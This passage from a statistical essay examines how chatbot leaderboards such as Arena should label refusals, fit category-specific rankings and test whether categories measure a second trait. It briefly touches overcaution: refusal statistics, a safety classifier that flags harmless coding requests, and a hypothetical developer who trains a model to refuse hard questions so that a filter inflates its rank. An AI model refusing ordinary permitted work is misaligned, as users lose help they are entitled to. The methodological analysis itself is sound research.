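Such a filter can change the result in the earlier example, where models A and B had 1,000 votes between them, 100 of those on refusal-triggering prompts, and A led by 10 points. Suppose A declines 80 of the refusal-triggering prompts and wins 10 of those votes, then answers the other 20 and wins 10. The filter removes the 80 votes with a refusal, of which A won 10 and lost 70, so A's lead grows to 34 points. A and B then look equally good on the 20 refusal-triggering prompts that remain, although A won only 20 of the original 100.

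Someone who wants a ranking for ordinary prompts might accept this, since removing all 100 refusal-triggering prompts would give nearly the same lead, 35 points. But the response filter can also raise a model's ranking for refusing. Suppose another model wins half its votes on most prompts but only 20% on difficult chemistry questions, which make up a tenth of the prompts. Overall it wins 47% and trails its opponents by 21 points. If its developer trains it to decline those chemistry questions, the filter deletes them and the model ties with its opponents. A filter based on the prompt would remove the same questions whether or not the model answered them, so the developer would gain nothing by training it to refuse.

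The response filter also leaves different pairs of models with different mixes of prompts. It keeps votes on sensitive requests when both models are permissive, but removes many of them when either model is cautious. In the earlier example, an uneven mix like this put two identical models 24 points apart. Keeping only the votes with a refusal would be no better. In most of those votes, one model refused and the other answered, so the ranking would mostly reflect how rarely each model refuses.

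In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) audited three small open models for bias between nationalities. They collected 720 responses, then removed the refusals, as many such audits do. All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It had refused prompts about North Koreans about twice as often as prompts about Americans (2.15 times in one dataset and 1.76 times in the other), and the filter removed all the evidence of this. Kashif and colleagues recommend keeping refusal as an outcome and reporting its rate separately.

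That is sensible for leaderboards too. Response labels are the right tool for measuring how often each model refuses or, as Pasch did, how voters react to a refusal, but leaderboards shouldn't use them to decide which votes count.

Even a category unrelated to refusals can depend on responses. Arena's coding rule originally checked both the prompt and the models' answers for code blocks, so a vote on an ambiguous request could be counted as coding because a model answered with code.

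### Using a fixed panel of models

The better approach is to send every prompt to the same panel of models and record the share that decline it on ethical or policy grounds. With ten models, for instance, an analyst could label a prompt refusal-triggering if at least three decline. The label then doesn't depend on which two models appeared in the vote or which one won. The analyst could also use the share itself as a graded measure, which avoids choosing a threshold.

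Each Arena vote includes only two responses, so the panel has to answer the prompts separately. Ten models would have to produce nearly 1.4 million answers to cover the 135,634 votes that Jung and colleagues sorted. A lightweight content filter could select the likely candidates first, and the panel could then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the filter had missed.

Ten answers are also a small sample. If models decline a prompt 30% of the time on average, a panel of ten will produce fewer than three refusals in about 38% of cases. Asking each model several times reduces the error from randomness in its answers, but not the error from the choice of models.

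The choice of models for the panel matters a lot. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 8% of them, while Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode complied with 38%. A panel of models like Llama would label many more prompts as refusal-triggering than a panel of models like Qwen. The panel should therefore include models from several developers, and the analyst should publish the list of models.

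The main weakness of a fixed panel is that it goes out of date. A panel chosen in 2024 will keep marking prompts that current models answer, and will miss prompts that only newer models decline. Replacing its members solves this but changes the labels on old prompts, which is the same problem Arena's new coding rule causes. An analyst may also be unable to keep the old panel, because companies retire their closed models. Open-weight models are safer in this respect because anyone can download and run them. If the panel has to change, running both versions on the same sample of prompts would show how many labels change.

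### What counts as a refusal

Models fail to do what a user asks for several reasons, and only some of them concern ethics. Li, Wang and colleagues classified 3,200 responses by what the model actually did, because models sometimes say they will refuse and then answer anyway. They then sorted the refusals by the reason given. The table shows their results, converted to shares of all responses.

| Response | Approximate share |
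|---|---|
| Full answer | 17% |
| Partial answer | 4% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 54% |
| Refusal with no reason given | 18% |
| Refusal citing the model's rules | 5% |
| Refusal citing inability | 1% |
| Block by an outside filter | 2% |

The researchers chose these prompts because they were harmful, so ordinary traffic would contain far fewer refusals, and inability would probably account for a larger share of them. A text model's refusal to draw a picture, for example, is not evidence of caution. In September 2025 Arena began removing image requests that visitors had mistakenly sent to text models. Because this filter works on prompts, it removes one common kind of technical refusal without checking which model refused.

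Bare refusals, which give no reason, are harder to classify. "I can't help with that" is probably an ethical objection if the request was for malware, and a lack of ability if it was to book a flight, so the labeller has to read the prompt too. If it relied only on the stated reason, it would treat models very unevenly, because 92% of GPT-4o's refusals were bare, while Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals.

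Partial answers need their own category. A model might explain how a type of scam works but decline to write the message, and a voter might prefer that to a poor full answer. Even among the outright refusals, 39% included some substantive alternative, such as safer information. Kashif and colleagues also found responses that began with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered the question. They recommend recording these separately instead of counting them as either refusal or compliance.

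Searching for stock phrases becomes a less reliable way to identify refusals as models' wording changes. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. A search for "I'm sorry" would miss almost all of the newer refusals. Phrases such as "I can't" should stay useful for longer, since 90% of the refusals in the study directly stated that the model would not do what the user asked.

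A language model can read the whole response instead. Li, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which agreed with human labels on whether the model had complied in 95 of 100 test cases. (It also declined to classify about 0.5% of the full set.)

### Filters outside the model

Sometimes a separate system intercepts a request before the model can answer. The 2% of requests that were blocked returned only an error message. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has a filter that usually substitutes another model's answer.

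According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI classifiers check requests for topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and users received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests. Anthropic's support page describes similar fallbacks for Fable 5.1.

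*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that it notifies users.

When Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, a refusal classifier would not flag the answer, since it may be a good one. But if the leaderboard lists that answer under Fable 5, the vote measures the wrong model. The effect on the overall score is probably small. If substitution affected 5% of votes and lowered the win rate on them by 5 percentage points, it would lower Fable 5's score by about 2 Elo points. In a cybersecurity category, however, most of the votes might be on answers from Opus 4.8. Someone choosing a product would want those votes included, because customers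 get the same substitutions, while someone comparing the models themselves would want them left out.

The filter can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch. It restored access with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On 12 July, Arena limited Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards to votes from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason, but such a cutoff would make sense for separating votes collected under different filters.

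Other models would answer those debugging requests, so a panel of them would label the requests as ordinary. That seems right for a ranking, since any votes Fable 5 loses because its filter blocks ordinary work should count as ordinary losses.

### How labelling errors shrink a difference

A refusal classifier can perform very well in testing and still be wrong about many of the responses it flags, because refusals are rare in ordinary traffic. If 3% of a model's 10,000 responses are refusals, a classifier that catches 94% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other responses will flag 282 refusals and 97 non-refusals, so about a quarter of its flags will be wrong.

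| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 300 | 282 |
| Other responses | 9,700 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 379 |

Only 282 of the 379 flagged responses, or 74%, are refusals. On a test set like the one from Li, Wang and colleagues, where 77% of responses were refusals, 99.7% of the responses the same classifier flagged would be refusals, so its designers could easily miss the problem.

The false alarms make refusals look less costly than they are. Suppose the model wins 20% of votes when it refuses and 55% when it answers. Among the flagged responses its win rate is

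0.744 × 20% + 0.256 × 55% ≈ 29%

Among the unflagged responses it stays very close to 55%, because only 18 of the 9,621 are missed refusals. The measured difference is therefore 26 percentage points instead of 35. Catching every refusal would hardly help, since still only 76% of flagged responses would be refusals. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 97%.

The classifier estimates the effect of refusals on the overall score much more accurately because it overestimates their share and underestimates the score difference, and the two errors nearly cancel, as with the broadened "sensitive" category earlier. The true effect is 3% of 35 points, or 1.05 percentage points, and the measured effect is 3.79% of 26 points, or about 0.98.

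All this assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at random. If it does, an analyst who knows the error rates can correct the measured difference. Errors that fall mostly on one model or one kind of prompt are more dangerous. In one of their datasets, Kashif and colleagues found that their search pattern had missed 20 refusals because Llama used a curly apostrophe in "can't" instead of a straight one. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans. Before the correction, Llama appeared to refuse those prompts only 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, but the correct figure was 1.76. An analyst comparing AI models should therefore check a sample of each model's labels by hand.

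## Fitting a ranking for each category and testing the differences

Two rankings fitted to different votes will differ by chance, even if the kind of prompt doesn't affect how people vote. An analyst who suspects that a category distorts the overall ranking therefore has to measure how far each model's strength shifts in that category and compare this with the shift expected by chance.

### Adding a shift for each category

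The starting point is the pooled fit. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena compar:IA, uses a typical one, a logistic regression that leaves out ties and codes each vote as +1 in one model's column and −1 in the other's.

To let the prompt matter, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, replace each model's single strength with

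s_i(x) = b_0i + x·b_i

Here x has a 1 for each category the prompt belongs to and a 0 for each of the others. The number b_0i is model i's strength on prompts in none of the categories, and b_i lists how much that strength shifts in each category. The chance that i beats j still depends only on s_i(x) − s_j(x), so one larger logistic regression can estimate b_0i and b_i for all models together.

The shifts need a fixed scale, just as the strengths do in the pooled fit. Avelar Menendez and colleagues require the baseline strengths, and the shifts within each category, to sum to zero across models. In the earlier two-model example, this gives A a strength of 17 Elo points on ordinary prompts and B a strength of −17. On refusal-triggering prompts, A shifts by −138 and B by +138, which turns A's lead of 35 into a deficit of 241.

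Each shift is relative to the average model. If nearly every model declines a request, a model that also declines it will have a shift near zero, however annoyed the voters are. Frick and colleagues address this using Arena's "both are bad" votes. They add an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength to the formula, which makes a "both are bad" vote more likely when both real models are weak. This could be useful for prompts that most models decline.

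When prompts can have several labels, a shift differs from the change in a separate category ranking. Suppose refusal-triggering prompts are often role-play, and model A is bad at role-play. A ranking fitted only to refusal-triggering prompts combines A's weakness at role-play with any weakness on refusal-triggering prompts themselves. The larger regression can separate the two if it includes a role-play label. *What Wins a Vote?* uses extra terms in a similar way to adjust for differences in how the two answers look.

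The baseline describes only prompts with no labels, which may be an unusual minority. It differs from the pooled ranking, which would be a poor comparison because it includes the category's own votes. If the only label marks refusal-triggering prompts, the baseline describes all other prompts, which is the right comparison.

### Testing whether the shifts are real

The larger model always fits the votes at least as well as the pooled one, because it has more parameters. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the category has no effect, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters in the larger model.

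Suppose A wins 495 of 900 votes on ordinary prompts and 20 of 100 on refusal-triggering ones. With one win rate for all 1,000 votes, the log-likelihood is −692.7. With a separate rate for each category, it is −669.4. Twice the difference is 46.7, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one extra parameter, so 100 votes on refusal-triggering prompts are plenty to detect an effect this large.

On a leaderboard with 53 models, a category adds 52 free shifts, and the threshold rises to about 70. A test of all the models together can therefore miss an effect confined to two or three of them.

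The test also assumes that votes are independent, which is doubtful when one visitor votes several times in the same conversation. Avelar Menendez and colleagues split long conversations into separate comparisons and treated them as independent, so their results are probably somewhat less certain than they appear. Resampling whole conversations or visitors, instead of single votes, would give more realistic error estimates. Arena's weights also complicate the test, because the test statistic from a weighted fit no longer follows the standard chi-squared distribution. An analyst can avoid relying on that distribution by shuffling the category labels among each pair's votes, refitting the model, and repeating this a thousand times. The category matters if the real labels improve the fit more than nearly all the shuffled ones do.

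A simpler check is to fit both models to, say, 80% of the conversations and see which better predicts the votes in the rest. Shifts that merely reproduce noise in the first set will make the predictions worse.

An analyst who tests 53 categories at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.1% for each category. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories flagged as different. An analyst who suspected refusals before looking at the votes, and tests only that category, does not need either correction.

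### How many votes a category needs

For n votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the gap in their ratings is 2/√n in log-odds. With 500 votes, that is 0.089, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 0.175. Multiplying by 174 converts the margin to about 30 Elo points.

| Votes between the two models | 95% margin on the gap | Difference that a test would detect four times in five |
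|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 points | 97 points |
| 500 | ±30 points | 44 points |
| 1,000 | ±22 points | 31 points |
| 5,000 | ±10 points | 14 points |
| 20,000 | ±5 points | 7 points |

The last column assumes the analyst already knows the gap on other prompts precisely. Lopsided results give wider margins. For example, if one model wins 20% of 500 votes, the margin is ±38 points.

Most of the evidence about how two models on a leaderboard compare comes from votes on their matchups with other models. If every pair meets equally often, each of the two needs about 1,000 votes in the category to reach the ±30 margin, because errors in both scores add to the error in the gap. If refusal-triggering prompts made up 3% of the 135,634 votes that Jung and colleagues studied, each of the 53 models would have about 150 votes in the category, and the margin would be nearly ±80 points. That margin is small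 enough to detect the 276-point swing in the two-model example but too large to detect a 40-point swing.

Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for database queries would take 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such queries, which means around a million votes overall. Even then, the ranking would be only roughly stable. With 5,000 votes alone for 34 models, the typical gap between two models would still have a margin of about ±55 points.

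### Why ranks need their own confidence sets

Jung and colleagues found that the model Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on prompts about political and historical disputes than it did overall, but they noted that Kimi's sample was small. The category had only 1,158 prompts. A model with an average share of them would have about 32 votes after excluding ties, and its score would have a margin of error of about ±120 points.

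The range of ranks that margin implies depends on the gaps between models' scores. A small error can swap two models that are 1 point apart, while a model 40 points from its neighbours keeps its rank despite much larger errors. Arena bases its rank spread on whether the intervals around individual scores overlap, but this can miss a real difference. If two scores are 15 points apart and each has an independent margin of ±10, the intervals overlap, but the margin on the difference is about ±14, so the difference is distinguishable from zero.

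Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore start from the gaps:

1. They estimate the gap between each pair of models on the chosen kind of prompt, along with its standard error.
2. They widen the intervals for all the gaps by a common multiplier, which they find by simulation, so that there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true gap.
3. For each model, they count the rivals that are clearly stronger and those that are clearly weaker.

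Among ten models, one with two clearly stronger rivals and three clearly weaker ones could rank anywhere from 3rd to 7th. The multiplier used to calculate the margin depends on how many gaps are compared at once. For a single gap, it is 1.96. If all the scores are equally precise, it is about 2.7 for one model's rank among ten, which involves nine gaps, and about 3.2 for all ten ranks together. Using 3.2 widens the ±30 margin from 500 votes to ±49.

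They applied this to ten models in the Arena release of about 140,000 votes, leaving out ties and using ten labels that came with the data. The table shows estimated ranks for four models, with each rank's 95% set in brackets.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1 only) | 2 (1–7) |
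| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10 only) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the sets are wide. Of the 100 combinations of model and label, only two have a set containing a single rank, and six of the ten models could be first in mathematics. But some differences between labels are hard to dismiss. Qwen-Max's sets for code and specificity do not overlap, and neither do Grok-4's for code and creativity. The contrast is sharper for combinations of labels. Grok-4 came last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and each of those sets contains only one rank.

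Each set has a 95% chance of containing the true rank, so about five of the 100 could miss it, and readers tend to notice the most striking sets. Each column also describes prompts with that label and no other, but real prompts often have several. One example in the data, a request for brand names combining Lego and résumé building, has three. If few prompts are specific without also needing domain knowledge or problem-solving, Grok-4's first place for specificity depends heavily on the assumption that the labels' shifts add together.

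Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the same method to an older Arena dataset with five models, letting each model's strength vary with prompt length. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), the top two places were certain. Above 1,127 tokens, any of the five models could have been in any place. The votes gave too little evidence to rank the models on long prompts, though the models may still differ in quality.

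### How closely category rankings follow the overall one

Comparing each category's whole ranking with the overall one is a quick way to look for unusual categories. Jung and colleagues did this for 53 subject categories, using votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They ranked the models by win rate in each category, leaving out ties and smoothing the rates to allow for small samples. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each category's ranking and the overall one. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

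The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis, at 0.60, followed by web front-end work at 0.70 and simple factual queries at 0.76. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The researchers used a language model to explain those wins, and it attributed them to correct and precise handling of structured data. The explanation is plausible, but that is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any result.

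Noise alone lowers these correlations. In a category of average size, each model would have about 70 decisive votes, and its score would have a standard error of about 42 Elo points. If the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 80 points, which is a reasonable assumption, the expected correlation would be about 0.9 even if the category had no effect. Under the same assumption, noise could explain a correlation of 0.60 only if the category had fewer than about 300 decisive votes in total. The best benchmark for each category would be random samples of the same number of votes.

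To check whether their choice of categories mattered, Jung and colleagues repeated the grouping with different numbers of clusters and compared which prompts ended up in the most and least divergent categories. The results agreed for 86% of prompts. Every repetition used the same votes, so this check doesn't rule out chance variation in the votes.

The correlation can also stay high when one model's rank changes a lot. If a model rose from 19th to 1st in a list of 53 and the others kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.986. So the researchers also compared each model's win rate in a category with its win rate in all the others, using a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error. MiniMax-M1 had the largest deviation, with a z-score above 8 in mathematics. It won 138 mathematics votes and lost 30, and ranked 1st in that category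 but 19th overall.

With 53 models and 53 categories there are 2,809 possible tests, so the Bonferroni correction raises the z-score threshold from 1.96 to about 4.3. MiniMax-M1's mathematics result is well above this. Its results in two narrower subjects, algebra (5.4) and advanced number theory (4.2), are harder to judge. For a search through every model and all 400 of the smallest clusters, the threshold would be about 4.7, which is above the number theory score, but it would be lower for a search limited to mathematics.

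The z-test uses raw win rates, so it also assumes that a model faces equally strong opponents in the category and elsewhere. Arena's random pairing makes this roughly true for large samples. With only 30 or 40 votes, the shifts from a Bradley–Terry fit are safer because they account for opponent strength.

### Estimating categories with few votes

Separate rankings waste information when categories resemble each other. A model that does well on algebra and coding will probably do well on physics too, even if it has only a dozen physics votes. Low-rank models use this by building every category's ranking from a few shared components. With three components, model i's strength in category c is

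s_ic = u_i1·v_c1 + u_i2·v_c2 + u_i3·v_c3

The u values describe how much of each component a model has, and the v values describe how much each component matters in a category. Votes on coding prompts help estimate a model's u values, which then help predict its strength in physics.

In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) compared separate rankings for each category with a low-rank method, using 81,150 Arena votes between 30 models in ten categories. The separate rankings require estimating 290 numbers, while the low-rank method with three components requires 108. With 20% of the votes, the separate rankings had 1.24 times as much random error as the low-rank method. With 5%, the ratio was 1.5, about the difference that doubling the number of votes would make. With 2%, or 1,623 votes, the separate rankings had 5.5 times the error and were close to useless.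 The low-rank method still worked, although its 95% intervals contained the benchmark value only 91.5% of the time.

The crucial assumption is that a few components explain every category. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun found that three explained about 95% of the variation in their table of strengths, which sounds reassuring. But suppose all ten categories vary equally, and half the variation in one of them comes from a trait that matters nowhere else. That trait would account for exactly 5% of the total, and a three-component model could discard it. A model's readiness to answer touchy requests might well be such a trait, and none of the ten categories was for refusals. The method is good for estimating a sparse category that resembles the others, but it tends to smooth away the very thing that would make refusals unusual. (Some of the missing 5% is presumably noise.)

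Frick and colleagues predict each AI model's strength from the prompt, without using categories. They trained their predictor on up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 models and tested it on 41,507 held-out votes. The pooled ranking predicted votes better than coin flips, and letting the strengths depend on the prompt added a further improvement several times as large.

This is strong evidence that the prompt matters, but it doesn't show that the order of the models changes. The predictor could improve just by learning that gaps are wide on hard prompts and narrow on easy ones. A separate experiment shows that the order does change. Frick and colleagues built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength, and entered it on Arena in January 2025 as if it were a single model. A router can beat the best model available to it only if that model is not the best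 on every prompt. The router scored 1389, while the best model available to it scored 1364.

The predictor can also rank models for a category from its prompts alone. In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, it needed only 100 to 250 prompts for its combined ranking to come close to one fitted to the category's own votes. An analyst with 200 refusal-triggering prompts could estimate a ranking without collecting new votes. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the predictor had learned which models refuse which prompts, and the tests covered only common categories. This method is a good way to find suspicious categories, but the analyst should confirm them with real votes.

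### Close scores or a category effect

A change of leader is weak evidence of a category effect if the top models were nearly tied. Huang and colleagues changed the leader by deleting just two of 57,477 votes (0.003%), and the models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 models had lost to a far weaker model. Deleting an upset like that moves the score of a model with 4,000 votes by only about a fifth of an Elo point, so the two leaders must have been almost exactly tied.

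We can learn little about prompt categories from this result. After Huang and colleagues removed all votes involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a stricter test, counting a swap only if the lower model's whole confidence interval ended up above the other's. Such swaps took on average 13 times as many targeted changes to the votes, but in several datasets they were still possible within the limit of 5% of votes. Even a significant gap can therefore depend on a small set of votes chosen for their influence.

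The fair comparison for deleting a category is deleting votes at random, because a category is not picked for its influence. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of votes 100 times, the leader changed in 23 of the trials. If deleting a category with 1% of those votes also changed the leader, that result would be one that random deletion produces nearly a quarter of the time. In the other eight datasets they tested, which included sports results, the leader never changed.

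How much the gap between two models changes is more informative than whether they swap ranks. If the gap has a standard error of 5 Elo points, deleting a random 3% of votes typically moves it by about 0.9 points. Deleting refusal-triggering prompts that account for the same share of votes would move it by about 7 points at the win rates in the two-model example, whether or not the models swapped ranks.

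Even a large, well-tested change shows that the ranking differs in the category, but not why. About 1,500 votes would usually be enough to detect model A's lead shrinking from 35 points to 10 on trivial prompts, where voters have less to choose between. A reversal is harder to explain that way, but it also has several possible causes. Model B might win on refusal-triggering prompts because voters punish A's refusals, or because B writes better answers to the kind of question that triggers them. The category rankings look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires separately testing the effect of the kind of question.

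## Testing whether a category measures a second trait

Item response theory (IRT), an approach borrowed from school testing, has one formula for a category that only stretches or shrinks the gaps between models and another for a category that also measures a second trait. An analyst can check how well each formula fits the votes.

### Why difficulty drops out of a comparison

The usual IRT model for questions that a test-taker either passes or fails is the two-parameter model, which Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, credit to a 1968 work by Birnbaum:

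P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%.
- a is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve that turns a difference in strength into a win rate.

With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of passing a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Raising a to 2 changes these to 88% and 2%.

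To get from passes to votes, suppose two models answer the same prompt, and the voter picks the passing answer whenever only one of them passes. If the models pass or fail independently, the odds that the passing answer came from model i are i's odds of passing divided by j's. In log-odds the division becomes a subtraction:

a(θ_i − b) − a(θ_j − b) = a(θ_i − θ_j)

The difficulty b cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with every gap between models multiplied by a. A category of harder prompts therefore need not change the order of the models or the gaps between them.

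Difficulty does affect how often a vote is decided, meaning that exactly one model passes. Suppose two models have abilities 1 and 0, and discrimination a is 1. Half the votes are decided at difficulty 0, but only 16% at difficulty 3, because usually both models fail. The stronger model wins 73% of the decided votes in both cases, a lead of 174 Elo points. But if every undecided vote counts as half a win for each side, as ties do on Arena, the lead is 82 points on the easier prompts and only 25 on the harder ones. Analysts estimating discrimination should therefore drop the ties or model them separately.

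Discrimination (a) doesn't cancel. A category with a quarter of the usual discrimination shrinks every gap between models to a quarter of its size, but no positive value of a changes which model leads. The multiplier that Bakshi and colleagues fitted to votes between related models works the same way. At 1.37, it raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%.

Only the ratios between discriminations are meaningful, because doubling every a and halving every gap in ability would predict exactly the same votes. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which gives each automated judge its own multiplier, includes a theorem to this effect. The simplest way for a leaderboard to set the scale is to use a = 1 for ordinary prompts. The same paper points out that the multipliers cannot be estimated if every model is equally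 good, since there are no gaps to multiply. Ten leading models within 29 points of each other are nearly equal, so estimating a category's discrimination also requires votes on much weaker models.

### Adding a second trait

A reversal needs another term. For a vote in category c, the two-trait model is

P(i beats j in category c) = σ(a_c(θ_i − θ_j) + d_c(φ_i − φ_j))

Here θ is general helpfulness and φ (phi) is the second trait, which might be willingness to answer sensitive requests. The weights a_c and d_c are how much θ and φ, respectively, count in category c. For ordinary prompts, d_c is zero.

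In the two-model example, A leads by 35 points on ordinary prompts and trails by 241 on refusal-triggering ones. The second term must contribute −276 points if helpfulness counts fully in both categories, or −258 if it counts half as much on refusal-triggering prompts. We can't determine which is correct from votes between only two models.

Adding more models helps only up to a point, because with a single unusual category, φ can be set to fit each model's results. The "second trait" is then just the category shift from the previous section under a new name. A real trait should appear in more than one group of prompts. An analyst could split refusal-triggering prompts into, for example, questions about drugs, questions about hacking and requests for violent fiction, estimate the shifts separately, and see whether the same models gain and lose in all three. The analyst could also measure how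 often each model refuses a fixed set of prompts and compare that rate with φ.

Part of θ can be moved into φ without changing any prediction, so analysts commonly adopt the convention that the two are uncorrelated across models. If the strongest models are also the most willing to answer, the overlap is then counted under a_c, which makes the category seem to reward helpfulness more than it does.

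### Plotting a category against everything else

The simplest test is a scatter plot of each model's strength inside the category (vertical axis) against its strength on all prompts outside it (horizontal axis). Using the pooled ranking for the horizontal axis would count the category's votes on both axes and make the two measures look more alike than they are.

The table gives invented strengths, in Elo points, for five models in three categories.

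| Model | All other prompts | Trivial prompts | One-word answers | Refusal-triggering prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | +80 | +20 | −40 | −60 |
| W | +40 | +10 | −20 | +70 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Y | −40 | −10 | +20 | +50 |
| Z | −80 | −20 | +40 | −20 |

The trivial prompts give a straight line with a slope of 0.25. One trait explains this line, as it would any straight line with a positive slope.

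Scores on refusal-triggering prompts do not fall along a line. Models W and Y score far above the others, perhaps because they answer prompts that V, X and Z decline. If this scatter is larger than sampling error would produce, it suggests that the category measures a second trait.

Requests for one-word answers also give a straight line, but it slopes downward. The models that do best elsewhere do worst here, which could happen if they tend to write long answers. A single trait still fits the results, but a_c is negative because having more of the trait hurts a model in this category. An analyst should first check that the wins are not coded backwards.

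Even if the category measures only one trait, sampling error scatters the points around the line. Each of the 53 models that Jung and colleagues studied might have about 150 votes on refusal-triggering prompts, which would give its estimated strength a standard error of about 28 points. To test for scatter beyond this error, the analyst divides each model's vertical distance from the line by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. With one trait, the total should be around 51 (the 53 models minus two for fitting the line), and it should exceed 69 only 5% of the time. If a second trait typically moved models by 17 points, the total would exceed 69 about half the time. The test is approximate because the horizontal positions also have errors and the models' errors are not fully independent.

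A single trait can also produce a curve that keeps rising. On easy prompts, for instance, the good models may all do equally well while the weak ones lag, which flattens the right-hand end. Fitting a straight line to such a curve would leave scatter unrelated to refusals.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Analysts often summarize the plot as a correlation, but noisy strengths lower a correlation even when the underlying traits are identical. Psychometricians correct for this using each measure's *reliability*, the share of the variation in its estimates that is real and not sampling error:

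corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.60, and the models' strengths have a reliability of 0.90 on other prompts and 0.50 in the category. The corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.89. The category therefore ranks the models in nearly the same way as the other prompts, despite the much lower observed correlation.

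A reliability of 0.50 means the typical error is as large as the real spread between models. If the real strengths have a standard deviation of 80 points, a category with about 19 votes per model would have this reliability. One way to estimate reliability is to split the category's conversations into random halves, fit strengths to each half and correlate the two sets. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is 2r / (1 + r). Bakshi and colleagues instead refitted the strengths 100 times to resampled votes. They found reliabilities of 0.99 and 1.00 for the gaps between related models in their two datasets, and at least 0.96 with only a quarter of the votes. So on a large leaderboard, nearly all the noise will come from the category's estimates.

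The lowest figure from Jung and colleagues is a rank correlation of 0.60, for data processing. Under the same assumption about real strengths, a category of average size would have a reliability of about 0.78, and the correction would raise the correlation to 0.68. That is still well below 1, although the lowest of 53 correlations is probably low partly by chance.

Corrected correlations have wide margins of error. With 53 models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.39 to 0.75. Dividing both ends by the same square root as before gives an interval of 0.59 to 1.12 around the corrected estimate of 0.89, and it is this wide even if the reliabilities are known exactly. A correlation can't exceed 1, but the interval includes 1, so these data could come from one trait or from two moderately related ones.

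Noise in the strengths on the horizontal axis also flattens the line in the scatter plot. If those strengths have a reliability of 0.90, a true slope of 1 will appear as 0.90, and an analyst could mistake this flatter slope for lower discrimination.

### Comparing the fits on held-out votes

A more direct test is whether the second trait helps to predict votes that played no part in the fitting. There are three models to compare:

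1. one strength per model;
2. one strength per model, with a multiplier a_c for each category;
3. the full two-trait model.

The two-trait model could beat the simplest model just by fitting how wide the gaps are in each category, so it must also beat the version with multipliers to support the claim that a category measures a second trait.

The usual measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigned to the actual result. Bakshi and colleagues report it in millinats, or thousandths of a nat. Bradley–Terry with ties has a log loss of about 1,050 millinats per Arena vote. The researchers also tried more flexible models that learned several hidden dimensions for each AI model entirely from the votes. These reduced the loss by at most 0.2 millinats per vote, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of AI models that were not in the training data.

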